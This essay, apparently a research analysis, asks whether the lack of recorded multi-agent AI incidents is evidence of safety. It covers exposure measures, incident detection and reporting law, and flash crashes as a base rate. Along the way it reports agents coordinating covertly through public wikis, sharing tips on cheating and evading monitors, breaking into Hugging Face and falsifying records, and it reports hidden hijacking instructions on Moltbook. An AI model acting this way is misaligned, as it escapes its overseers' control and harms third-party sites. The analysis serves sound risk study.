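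It is also hard to measure how much agents have interacted. The number of agents is the easiest thing to count, but it gives equal weight to an agent that runs for a minute and one that runs for a week. Counting hours corrects for this, which matters if trouble takes time to build up, as it did over two weeks on OpenAI's first message board. But an agent can work all day without meeting another, so hours don't measure contact. Counting messages measures contact more directly but leaves out agents that affect each other by editing the same file. It also gives every message equal weight, although one argument over money is more of a test than a thousand routine confirmations.

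The number of possible pairs may be the best measure for failures that need two agents to find each other, such as collusion. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a tenfold increase in agents, from 100 to 1,000, increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, from 4,950 to 499,500.

A forecast can depend mostly on whether risk grows with the number of agents or the number of pairs. Suppose 100 agents work in one place for a year without an incident, which is consistent with an underlying rate of up to 3 incidents a year. The owner then plans to run 1,000 agents. The upper bound rises to 30 incidents a year if risk grows with the number of agents, or to about 300 if it grows with the number of pairs.

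The right measure of exposure depends on which agents can reach each other. In a team where every worker agent talks only to a lead agent, 100 agents have 99 links, and each new agent adds one more. On a message board that everyone can read, any agent can influence any other. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's board in July made about 719,000 possible pairs. Most of the agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, so counting them all as exposed to collusion would make the incident look much rarer per agent than it was among the agents that could talk to each other.

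### How often companies connect their agents

Nobody has published a count of how often AI agents interact with one another. The available figures cover related quantities, such as how many agents companies have or how many tools those agents can use.

The most direct evidence comes from Reid and colleagues, who talked to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. They found that, as of mid-2026, even companies with several agents rarely set them up to work together. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen any organisation deliberately link agents from different business functions through a common protocol. They thank ten people for these consultations, so this is a well-informed impression and not a survey. A company with something more ambitious in development also might not have mentioned it.

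Even when companies chain agents together, the agents often interact very little. In a customer-service system, for example, one agent may receive each query and pass it to a specialist. Reid and colleagues point out that often only one agent is active at a time, and that the specialist receives the whole conversation so far. This makes the kind of misunderstanding that put the contractor in business class unlikely. Counting every such transfer as an interaction would produce a huge number, but we would learn little from it about how agents behave when they have to negotiate or rely on each other's work.

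Product features also suggest that direct interaction between agents has been limited. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an agent to tools such as a calendar or a database. Only six supported Agent-to-Agent, a protocol that lets agents deal with each other directly, and all six were platforms for businesses. Actual use was probably lower still, because customers don't necessarily use every protocol a product supports. The figures are almost a year old, and more products may well support Agent-to-Agent by now.

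The index gives some reason to think that agents also interact without anyone planning it. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. A shop's agent may therefore have served other agents many times while its owner recorded only human customers. If these hidden interactions have been harmless, they should count as evidence of safety, but no one can say how many there have been.

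Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on just three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Interactions among products from many companies are therefore much less independent than the number of brands suggests. The index covers only products that the public can use, so it leaves out agents that AI companies run internally, and the largest known incident involved such agents.

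### Fast growth makes most exposure recent

The count of agent tools is much larger. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* analysed 177,436 MCP tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. In the last year of that period, the number of public tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. The share of downloads that went to tools that let an agent act on the world, for example by running code or controlling a web browser, rose from 24% to 65% over 16 months.

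Most of these tools connect an agent to ordinary software rather than to another agent. A developer may download one and never use it, or use it thousands of times a day. Software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the figures provide little evidence about other kinds of agents, such as those that buy and sell. By January 2026 there were more than 1,200 packages of payment tools, up from 46 a year earlier, but AISI did not measure how often the recipient of a payment was another agent.

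The tool count is more useful as a sign of how fast things are changing. If exposure doubles every six months, about half of all exposure to date occurred in the last six months. A two-year record of safe interaction between agents would then mostly reflect the past few months. The earlier interactions also involved weaker agents.

AI companies should be able to count interactions between agents better than outsiders can, but they also have trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that Claude made through customers' software. Anthropic could not reliably tell which calls came from the same agent, so it could not have counted agents, let alone interactions between them. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of calls and that only 0.8% of actions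 were irreversible.

Those percentages matter for exposure because a serious incident has little chance to develop when a person is watching the interaction and could undo it. Only about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions were irreversible. Anthropic also found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, and only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. These figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, when Anthropic already mentioned multi-agent systems that ran for hours. Still, most activity up to that point was short and supervised, whereas the OpenAI agents that caused trouble ran for long periods without supervision.

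### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and comment while people are supposed only to watch, opened in late January 2026 and within days claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Some appeared to found a religion and others to declare hostility to humanity, and the posts made news around the world. If 1.5 million agents really had been talking freely to each other, the site might by itself supply the missing exposure, and the absence of serious harm would be impressive.

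*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 of those accounts, or roughly 12%, had posted or commented. The security company Wiz found that the site had left its database open, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* states that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more accounts with a simple program. People could also pose as agents and post directly, because the site did not check whether a poster was an agent.

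It is harder to establish how many of the active accounts were autonomous. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which counted 175,036 agents over the site's first 61 days, states that its data cannot distinguish autonomous agents from those that people direct or operate. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell them apart by the timing of their posts. Most agents on the site run on software called OpenClaw, which activates them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, while prompts from a person will make its posting less regular.

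For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time between posts. Li classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. About 1,500 accounts therefore showed good signs of autonomy, a thousandth of the number the site advertised.

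The true number could be well above or below 1,500. An autonomous agent might post irregularly because it responds to some discussions more than others, or because its owner's computer keeps crashing. A person can also schedule posts at regular times. Li checked whether accounts that looked human-influenced wrote in a more promotional or task-like way, and found no connection. Better evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing came back first, as expected if people were paying attention to them, but an attentive owner does not necessarily write the posts. Li also could not classify more than 80% of the 55,932 accounts in the data, because they had posted too rarely.

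*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners shape even the agents that post on their own schedule, by writing files that set their beliefs, personality and rules for posting. People also used the site for large spam campaigns and for posts with hidden instructions meant to take over any agent that read them. If an agent did harm because its owner told it to, the case belongs with the Chinese spying campaign, not with cases of agents going wrong together.

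Agents also conversed less than the volume of posts suggests. Li found that 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post and not part of a longer exchange, and that agents very rarely returned each other's comments. Four accounts, apparently under common control, produced 32% of all comments. A few days after the site opened, Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents in the site's database. Even if someone had read them all and found no plotting, the rate of plots could still have been as high as about 740 per million conversations, by the rule of three.

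Moltbook provides some evidence about cascades in which each hijacked agent hijacks others. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found hidden instructions in 2.6% of the site's content. Many of the agents reading that content could use their owners' computers. If that much hostile text did not set off a cascade, cascades of this kind are probably not easy to start by accident. The site provides much less evidence about collusion and conflict, because agents that mostly leave single comments have little to gain from cooperating and little to fight over.

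### Where silence carries real weight

Programmers now use coding agents that start their own sub-agents, and someone who doubts that agents are dangerous together can point to this as a much better test than Moltbook. Reid and colleagues name it as the main exception to their finding that companies rarely connect agents on purpose. It is a large exception. According to Anthropic research, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

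No public figure shows how many of those hours involve sub-agents, but even cautious guesses give large numbers. If 100,000 people use such a product for 20 hours a week, and their agents hand over one job an hour to a sub-agent, that makes about 100 million handovers a year. If none of them caused a serious incident that anyone noticed, the upper bound on the incident rate would be about 3 in 100 million handovers. That record would count as evidence even though nobody designed it as an experiment. If agents were prone to wreck each other's work whenever they shared a task, programmers would have found out quickly, because the damage would have been to their own projects.

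The available measurements suggest that this record may be small. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, a study of Claude Code users by jellyfishresearch, found that 84% never ran more than two agents at once during a 30-day period. Several agents were running at once for about 7,000 hours, only 6.1% of the more than 7 million minutes of activity. This could overstate the interaction, because a programmer's two agents may be working on unrelated projects. It could also greatly understate it, because jellyfishresearch could not see the sub-agents that Claude Code started within a session, which are the ones that matter for the sceptic's argument.

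The lack of reported incidents from coding teams is evidence mainly about miscoordination and cascades inside a small team, because the agents belong to one person, usually run on one model and work towards one goal, and the lead agent can check the work the others return. It justifies a real reduction in the estimated risk of those failures, at least for damage bad enough to notice. The deletion of Matt Shumer's files may be an exception, but one such case among a hundred million handovers would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 3 to a little under 5 in 100 million.

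The coding record gives much less reason to lower the estimate for conflict between agents with different owners, because sub-agents on the same team have few opposing interests. It is also weak evidence about collusion in large groups. A lead agent with four helpers makes ten possible pairs, but most of the helpers never communicate with each other. OpenAI's 1,200 agents shared a board, had days to use it, and were given impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to cheat. Millions of small coding teams can finish their work safely without encountering those conditions.

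A company about to connect its purchasing agent to a supplier's sales agent therefore has very little relevant exposure to rely on. It can learn something from coding teams about whether its own agents will pass instructions to one another correctly, but not about how they will behave towards an agent that wants a higher price. Better figures would help. They should be obtainable for coding teams, since Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session, but in a deal between two companies' agents, each company normally sees only its own side.

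## Whether incidents would be noticed and recorded

If a purchasing agent and a sales agent talk each other into a bad deal, neither company may ever find out why. The argument from scarcity assumes that such failures come to light. But before an event can enter the record as a multi-agent incident, someone must notice that something went wrong, trace it to interaction between agents, report it in public, and file it where people who count such incidents will find it. The detection probability is the product of the chances of success at each step:

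recorded incidents ≈ true incidents × P(noticed) × P(traced) × P(reported) × P(filed)

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The product of the chances can be low even if every step usually works. For example, with chances of 80%, 70%, 60% and 90%, only about 30% of incidents would reach the record.

The invented example above assumed 2 incidents per unit of exposure if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. A tenth of a unit without incidents lowered the probability of high risk from 50% to 45%, assuming every incident would be detected. If each incident has only a 30% chance of detection, the expected number of recorded incidents over the same exposure falls to 0.06 if the risk is high and 0.003 if it is low. The probability of an empty record is then 94.2% if the risk is high and 99.7% if it is low, so an empty record lowers the probability of high risk only to 49%.

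Poor detection has the same effect as less exposure. With poor detection, an empty record over a full unit of exposure would lower the probability of high risk only to 36%, compared with 13% if people noticed and recorded every incident. If people detect 30% of incidents, the rule of three's upper bound on the incident rate after n interactions with none on record rises from 3/n to about 10/n.

A recorded incident is equally strong evidence when detection is poor. One incident in a tenth of a unit still raises the probability of high risk to about 95%, because missed incidents reduce the expected count by the same factor under both hypotheses. Someone who knows that detection is poor should therefore give less weight to quiet periods but not to recorded incidents, provided that the incidents are real.

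### An incident that passed for spam

The best evidence on detection comes from DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming that anyone can edit. In spring 2026, OpenAI was running agents on hard research questions and had apparently allowed them to read the web but not to post. The agents found they could edit old wikis anyway. They used DseWiki to leave each other answers, and tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors.

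Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents began posting on DseWiki on May 24 and that a moderator noticed the posts and deleted them as spam on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. They stopped on June 22, apart from a last flurry at the start of July. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective published the story on September 4.

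Someone noticed the posts within nine days, but it took three more months for anyone outside OpenAI to trace them to cooperating agents. The account names were an obvious clue, since roughly half of them referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). But a volunteer clearing junk off a quiet website has little reason to check whether the posts are replies to each other.

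OpenAI probably knew much earlier. The Nightingale researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, and they infer that staff found the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. It said the incident was a case of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. Congressman Pat Ryan said that after the attack on Hugging Face, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

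The OECD's incident monitor also misdated the incident. The AI-written summary in its entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the events to spring 2024, two years too early. Anyone who charts incidents by year from such summaries will place this one in a period when agents were much weaker and interacted much less.

### What turned up when people searched

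Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more sites that the agents had used. Five days after the Nightingale report, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that six sets of investigators agreed the agents had used more than ten other websites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18. Sydney Von Arx, whose group had found the activity on DseWiki, counted 23 and said, "We have no idea how much is out there." The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008.

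In October the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits and failed attempts to break into a note-taking tool, and attributed both to OpenAI's agents. The foundation also found heavy automated traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It presumably noticed the outage at the time, but identified a possible link to AI agents only about five months later.

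All of this came from one company's agents within a few months, so it adds little to the number of independent incidents. But it does show that a burst of new reports can come from more searching rather than more failures, and that a few months without reports can be weak evidence that no incidents occurred. More than three months passed between the first posts on DseWiki and the first public report. If exposure doubles every six months, about 29% of all exposure to date falls within the last three months, and incidents from that period may not have been reported yet.

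The overlap between the lists of websites could help estimate the detection probability. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose 12 of Yoon's 18 sites were also among Von Arx's 23. Yoon would have found about 52% of Von Arx's sites. If Yoon found the same share of all the sites, there would be about 35 in total. But this assumes the two searches were independent. Investigators who follow the same clues find the same easy sites and miss the same hard ones, so the true total would probably be higher.

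A defender of premise 3 can reply that the wikis were a minor matter. Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. Hugging Face, which has security staff, disclosed its break-in within five days of the agents' first commands on its servers. OpenAI said in September that a broader review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large. More damaging incidents are more likely to be noticed. If agents had together shut down a national bank for a week, we would know about the shutdown, though we might not know that agents caused it.

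I think this reply works for the largest disasters and saves part of the argument. The record contains no catastrophe caused by interacting agents, almost certainly because none has happened. But catastrophes would be rare at this stage even if the risk were high. Smaller failures should be more frequent and could give earlier warning, but they can go unrecorded, as when a volunteer moderator deletes them as spam.

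### Tracing a failure to interaction

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it described an attack by one autonomous agent. Five days later, OpenAI attributed it to a combination of agents (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Until then, as far as the public knew, the largest known multi-agent incident involved only one agent. Hugging Face could see what was happening on its own servers, but only OpenAI had the records that showed agents recruiting one another.

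*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the information investigators need to explain an agent's failure: logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Someone who submits a news story to a public database usually has none of this. If the agents belong to two companies, investigators need logs from both, and each company may have commercial or legal reasons to keep its own private.

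Some failures would be hard to trace even with every agent's log. The logs of the AI assistants that book up a town's restaurants would each show an assistant doing its best for its user, with no messages between assistants. The same is true of tacit collusion among pricing programs, which economists recognised in one market only years after it began. To detect such a failure, someone has to compare the overall result with what would have happened if the agents had not interacted. Making agents more honest would not help detect it, because each could give a true and complete account of its own reasons without revealing the failure.

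Joint cheating is different because agents have a reason to hide it, but they usually have to communicate, and their messages can reveal the cheating. Investigators found many of the other websites by searching for text and usernames that also appeared on DseWiki.

Agents may get better at hiding what they do. When moderators began deleting pages from DseWiki in June, an agent directed the others to a backup page. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their records. Much of what people know about the July attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, but Nolan reports that OpenAI found the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour.

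Concealment also undermines the assumption that detection is equally likely whether agents are dangerous or safe. Suppose people detect 30% of incidents if agents are fairly safe but only 10% if they are dangerous, because dangerous agents cover their tracks. A full unit with no recorded incidents would then lower the probability of high risk from 50% to 46%, rather than to the 36% that would follow if people detected 30% in both cases.

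### Who has to report

Few companies have had a legal duty to report what their agents do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on DseWiki. OpenAI has promised a voluntary framework.

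Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Reports are due within 15 days, or within two days in the most severe cases. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

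A report to a regulator does not necessarily reach the public. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the German wiki only after the press had covered the story, and would not say when the report had arrived. Officials do not seem to have a full count of incidents either. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many had happened, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

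The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft guidelines on this duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), repeat the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes a single system at fault and a single occurrence. They also criticise the lack of a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents.

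The wording is less restrictive than this criticism suggests, since a system that merely contributed to a harmful interaction could have led to the harm "indirectly". A stronger objection is that, in practice, when two companies' systems cause harm together, each company may examine its own system, find that it worked as designed, and sincerely conclude that it has nothing to report. An outsider might be the only person who sees the whole pattern, as happened with DseWiki.

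Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to become binding in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Article 73 reporting duty. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still lists the guidance as a draft. It gives the duty's starting date as December 2, 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A lack of Article 73 reports so far is therefore not evidence of safety.

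### Databases without a place for interaction

Researchers at MIT maintain a list of AI risks with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The last subdomain, 7.6, is multi-agent risks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, sorts its incidents by this list, but the version it publishes stops at 7.5, "AI welfare and rights". Of the 261 incidents it places in domain 7, which covers the safety and failures of AI systems, 253 are in 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness". A search of these categories for multi-agent incidents would find none, even if the database contained many.

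The MIT AI Risk Initiative also sorts the database's reports itself, using a language model. Its *AI Incident Tracker* places 22% of incidents in domain 7 and 35%, or 426 incidents, in the domain for malicious use, so domain 7 must hold about 270. The Initiative states that the "overwhelming majority" of these are in 7.3. If 7.3's share of domain 7 is about the same as in the AI Incident Database, only about eight incidents are left for the other five subdomains combined, including multi-agent risks.

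Even an exact count would be hard to trust. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared how two experts and eight language models classified ten incidents. On the subdomains, the models that did worse than the experts fell short by about one incident, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of ten. Only two of the incidents came from domain 7, so the test provides almost no information about whether a model can recognise a multi-agent failure.

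The method also allows only one subdomain per incident. The attack on Hugging Face could reasonably go under cyberattacks, AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks. A sorter could make a defensible choice every time and still leave the multi-agent subdomain (7.6) nearly empty. MIT suggests that future versions could score how relevant each category is to an incident, which would fix this. The models and the experts worked only from the submitted reports, so if a journalist did not mention a second agent, they could not have known about it.

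Filing is the easiest of the four steps to repair, because a misfiled report is still public and someone can reread it. People can find the attack on Hugging Face without a category. Misfiling matters mostly for small incidents that few people remember, and for anyone who relies on a database's counts without reading the entries.

### Pressures towards over-counting

Some factors make the record look worse than the truth. After July 2026, "rogue agents" became a popular press subject, and one run of events at OpenAI produced stories about Hugging Face, DseWiki, at least ten more websites, and Wikimedia. A database that logs each story separately could count the same underlying problem many times. Some of the details are also uncertain. Wikimedia only believes that the agents were OpenAI's, and it found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

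Incident records can also include laboratory research, as the OECD monitor's "hazard" entry on interacting agents does. That entry also covers the launch of a platform on which agents can manage money, which is not a failure. Enkrypt AI guards against unfounded entries by checking every record against a source.

People who work on multi-agent risks may also define them broadly. Fernández Ashman and colleagues, two of whom work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cite Pravda, a Russian network that got several AI models to repeat propaganda, as a case of multi-agent interaction. But if each model picked up the false claims from the same source, this was a correlated failure rather than an interaction.

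Over-counting and under-counting affect different incidents, so they don't cancel out. Press attention leads to multiple entries for famous cases at well-known AI companies, while unpublicized failures between two firms' agents go unrecorded. Even if the total were right, the records could still give a badly distorted picture of which failures are common.

False entries also weaken the evidence from a single report. Suppose that, in the invented example, an average of 0.05 false entries appear in a tenth of a unit, however dangerous agents are. With a 30% chance of detecting real incidents, one unchecked entry would raise the probability of high risk from 50% to only 66%, compared with 95% if every entry were genuine. An unchecked headline should therefore count for much less than the attack on Hugging Face, which deserves nearly full weight because outside investigators read the agents'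 records and OpenAI confirmed what had happened.

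## Trading algorithms as a base rate

AI agents have rarely dealt with agents that belong to someone else, so their record can't show how often such dealings go badly wrong. One alternative is to borrow a base rate from an older technology. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a reference class, which is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable. For example, an insurer with a new customer starts from the accident rate of other drivers, and that rate depends on whether it counts all drivers, drivers under 20, or only drivers under 20 with fast cars.

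Financial markets provide the longest record of autonomous programs interacting on a large scale. The programs buy and sell without asking a person each time, and they belong to rival firms with opposed interests. AI agents have had less of this kind of contact than any other. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that a single firm could make more than a million trades a day. She said high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and resell very quickly, was often estimated to make up at least half of all share trading.

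Most trading algorithms follow fixed rules, so they are not AI agents and can only be a partial guide to how AI agents behave. But they have already caused at least one unintended failure that spread through a whole market.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:42 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down 3.9% amid worry about Greece's finances. Five minutes later it was down 9.16%. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and closed down 3.2%.

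The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

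High trading volume often means that a market can absorb a large sale, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The weakness of this rule was that the program would sell faster in either case.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell them. There were few long-term buyers, and the price fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200.

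By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers began to return. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon started to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling. Some firms that normally stood ready to buy had withdrawn. Schapiro suggested that developers, who design trading programs around patterns in past data, may have programmed them to shut down when events stopped fitting those patterns. With few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price reached "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny that firms post as placeholders and never expect anyone to accept. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, shares in the consulting firm Accenture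 sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after E-mini trading had resumed. The New York Stock Exchange had already slowed its trading in Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades.

### Who caused it

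The regulators concluded that the large sale started the crash and that high-frequency traders then made it worse. Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, tested the second claim. They used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, and measured how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price from second to second. These traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and this pattern did not change during the crash. Slower traders who act as middlemen did change their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

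If this is right, the crash did not require the fast programs to malfunction or do anything unusual. Checking each one separately on an ordinary day might have revealed nothing wrong. The same could be true of AI agents, which companies mostly test one product at a time.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, rejected the official explanation. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012), Nanex argued that the fund company's program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, so it could hardly have pushed the price down, and that most of its sales came after the low point. Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in the data feeds that traders relied on. The official figures partly fit Nanex's account, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But according to a later study that Kirilenko and colleagues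 cite, half of the program's orders accepted whatever price was available. Regulators also concluded that quote flooding had not been a major factor.

In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with fraud and market manipulation. According to the charges, on the day of the flash crash, May 6, 2010, he had used modified trading software to place about $200 million of sell orders that he planned to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders believe that many people want to sell. The CFTC considered him significantly responsible for the imbalance between sellers and buyers that day. The closest parallel among AI agents is the Mythos 5 agent that planted hidden instructions for other people's AI tools, although no person had ordered that deception.

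These explanations are compatible, because a large sale, a spoofer and ordinary fast trading could all have contributed. Even with an unusually complete record of the futures trades, regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation and almost five years to charge Sarao. Investigators of a failure between two companies' agents would probably have a much less complete record.

### Thousands of crashes that nobody noticed

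Nanex also searched old price data and found that tiny crashes had been happening for years. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) counted 18,520 sudden falls and rises in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*. In each, a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, changing by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. Gizmodo gives the period as January 2006 to February 2011, which makes about 3,600 events a year, or 14 every trading day.

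Golub and colleagues write that the public learned of these small crashes only in late 2010, after Nanex had analysed the May crash. For more than four years, then, the chance of detecting a small crash was close to zero, although the price data were on file and many professionals were watching the market. People started looking only after a large failure gave them a reason to. Similarly, they found most of the websites that OpenAI's agents had used only after the story about DseWiki.

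It is less clear that the 18,520 events were failures of interaction. Johnson and colleagues think they were. They also think that markets change abruptly when trading becomes too fast for people to take part. Their evidence is the size of the price moves. Among events that last more than a second, the sizes follow a power law, meaning that large moves are rarer than small ones by a predictable amount. When shorter events are included, the sizes no longer fit that pattern. For crashes, they put the change at about 650 milliseconds, roughly how long a chess grandmaster takes to realise that her king is in checkmate.

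They explain the change with a model in which traders choose among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies based on the last m price movements. Programs that act within milliseconds have to be simple, so they can consider only a few past movements. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 100 traders would average about six per strategy. Traders with the same strategy buy or sell at the same moment.

This crowding can make price swings much larger. If 100 traders each buy or sell one share independently, most of the trades cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about 10 shares, the square root of 100. If they all follow the same strategy, the imbalance is 100 shares. In the model, price swings grow with the square root of the number of traders when strategies are plentiful, and in direct proportion to that number when strategies are scarce.

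Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on three model families, which might cause similar crowding. But a language model can respond to a situation in far more than 16 ways, and two agents with different instructions may act very differently. The model of Johnson and colleagues is a good reason to measure how similarly agents behave, but it doesn't show how similar their behavior is.

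Golub and colleagues found a more mundane cause in American trading rules adopted in 2005. The rules generally bar a trader from buying or selling on one exchange while another displays a better price, but they protect only the best-priced orders on each exchange. A trader can also mark an order as an "intermarket sweep", which makes the trader responsible for checking prices elsewhere. The exchange then fills the order immediately, even if this uses up its best prices and continues into worse ones. On October 7, 2008, shares in the bank Goldman Sachs fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and at once returned to their previous level. Of the 58 trades that made up the fall, 57 were marked as sweeps.

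Of the 5,140 events that Golub and colleagues examined, 68% began with sweep orders. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of events. A large order that uses up the good offers is hardly a multi-agent failure, even if a program sent it. Golub and colleagues could not classify 27.5% of their events. If the same share applied to all 18,520, about 5,100 would remain unexplained, or about 1,000 a year. That may be a better estimate of how many events could have come from programs reacting to one another, though it relies on data from four unusually turbulent months.

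*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports the most recent counts. Among 100 heavily traded shares, it found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on a single day in January, almost all in American Airlines shares, during a short squeeze, in which people who have bet against a share rush to buy it back. Without that day, the 2021 total would still be 969. These counts cannot be compared with the 18,520, which come from a different set of shares, but they show that such events continued long after regulators learned of them.

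Henrichs and colleagues found that the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell usually widened before an event. They suspect that traders cancel their offers, briefly leaving so few that the next large order moves the price a long way. Both people and programs can do this, so they think it matters little which is trading.

### Were markets worse without the programs?

On October 19, 1987, American share prices fell 22.6%, even though people still did most of the trading by hand. Markets can therefore crash without fast trading programs. A base rate meant to show what automation adds should include only failures beyond those that people would have caused anyway.

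Gao and Mizrach studied breakdowns in market quality for American shares from 1993 to 2011, a period that begins well before fast trading took over. They found breakdowns in every year. Outside the financial crisis, breakdowns became less common after the 2005 rules, when automated trading was spreading quickly. Despite the flash crash, 2010 did not have an unusual number of them.

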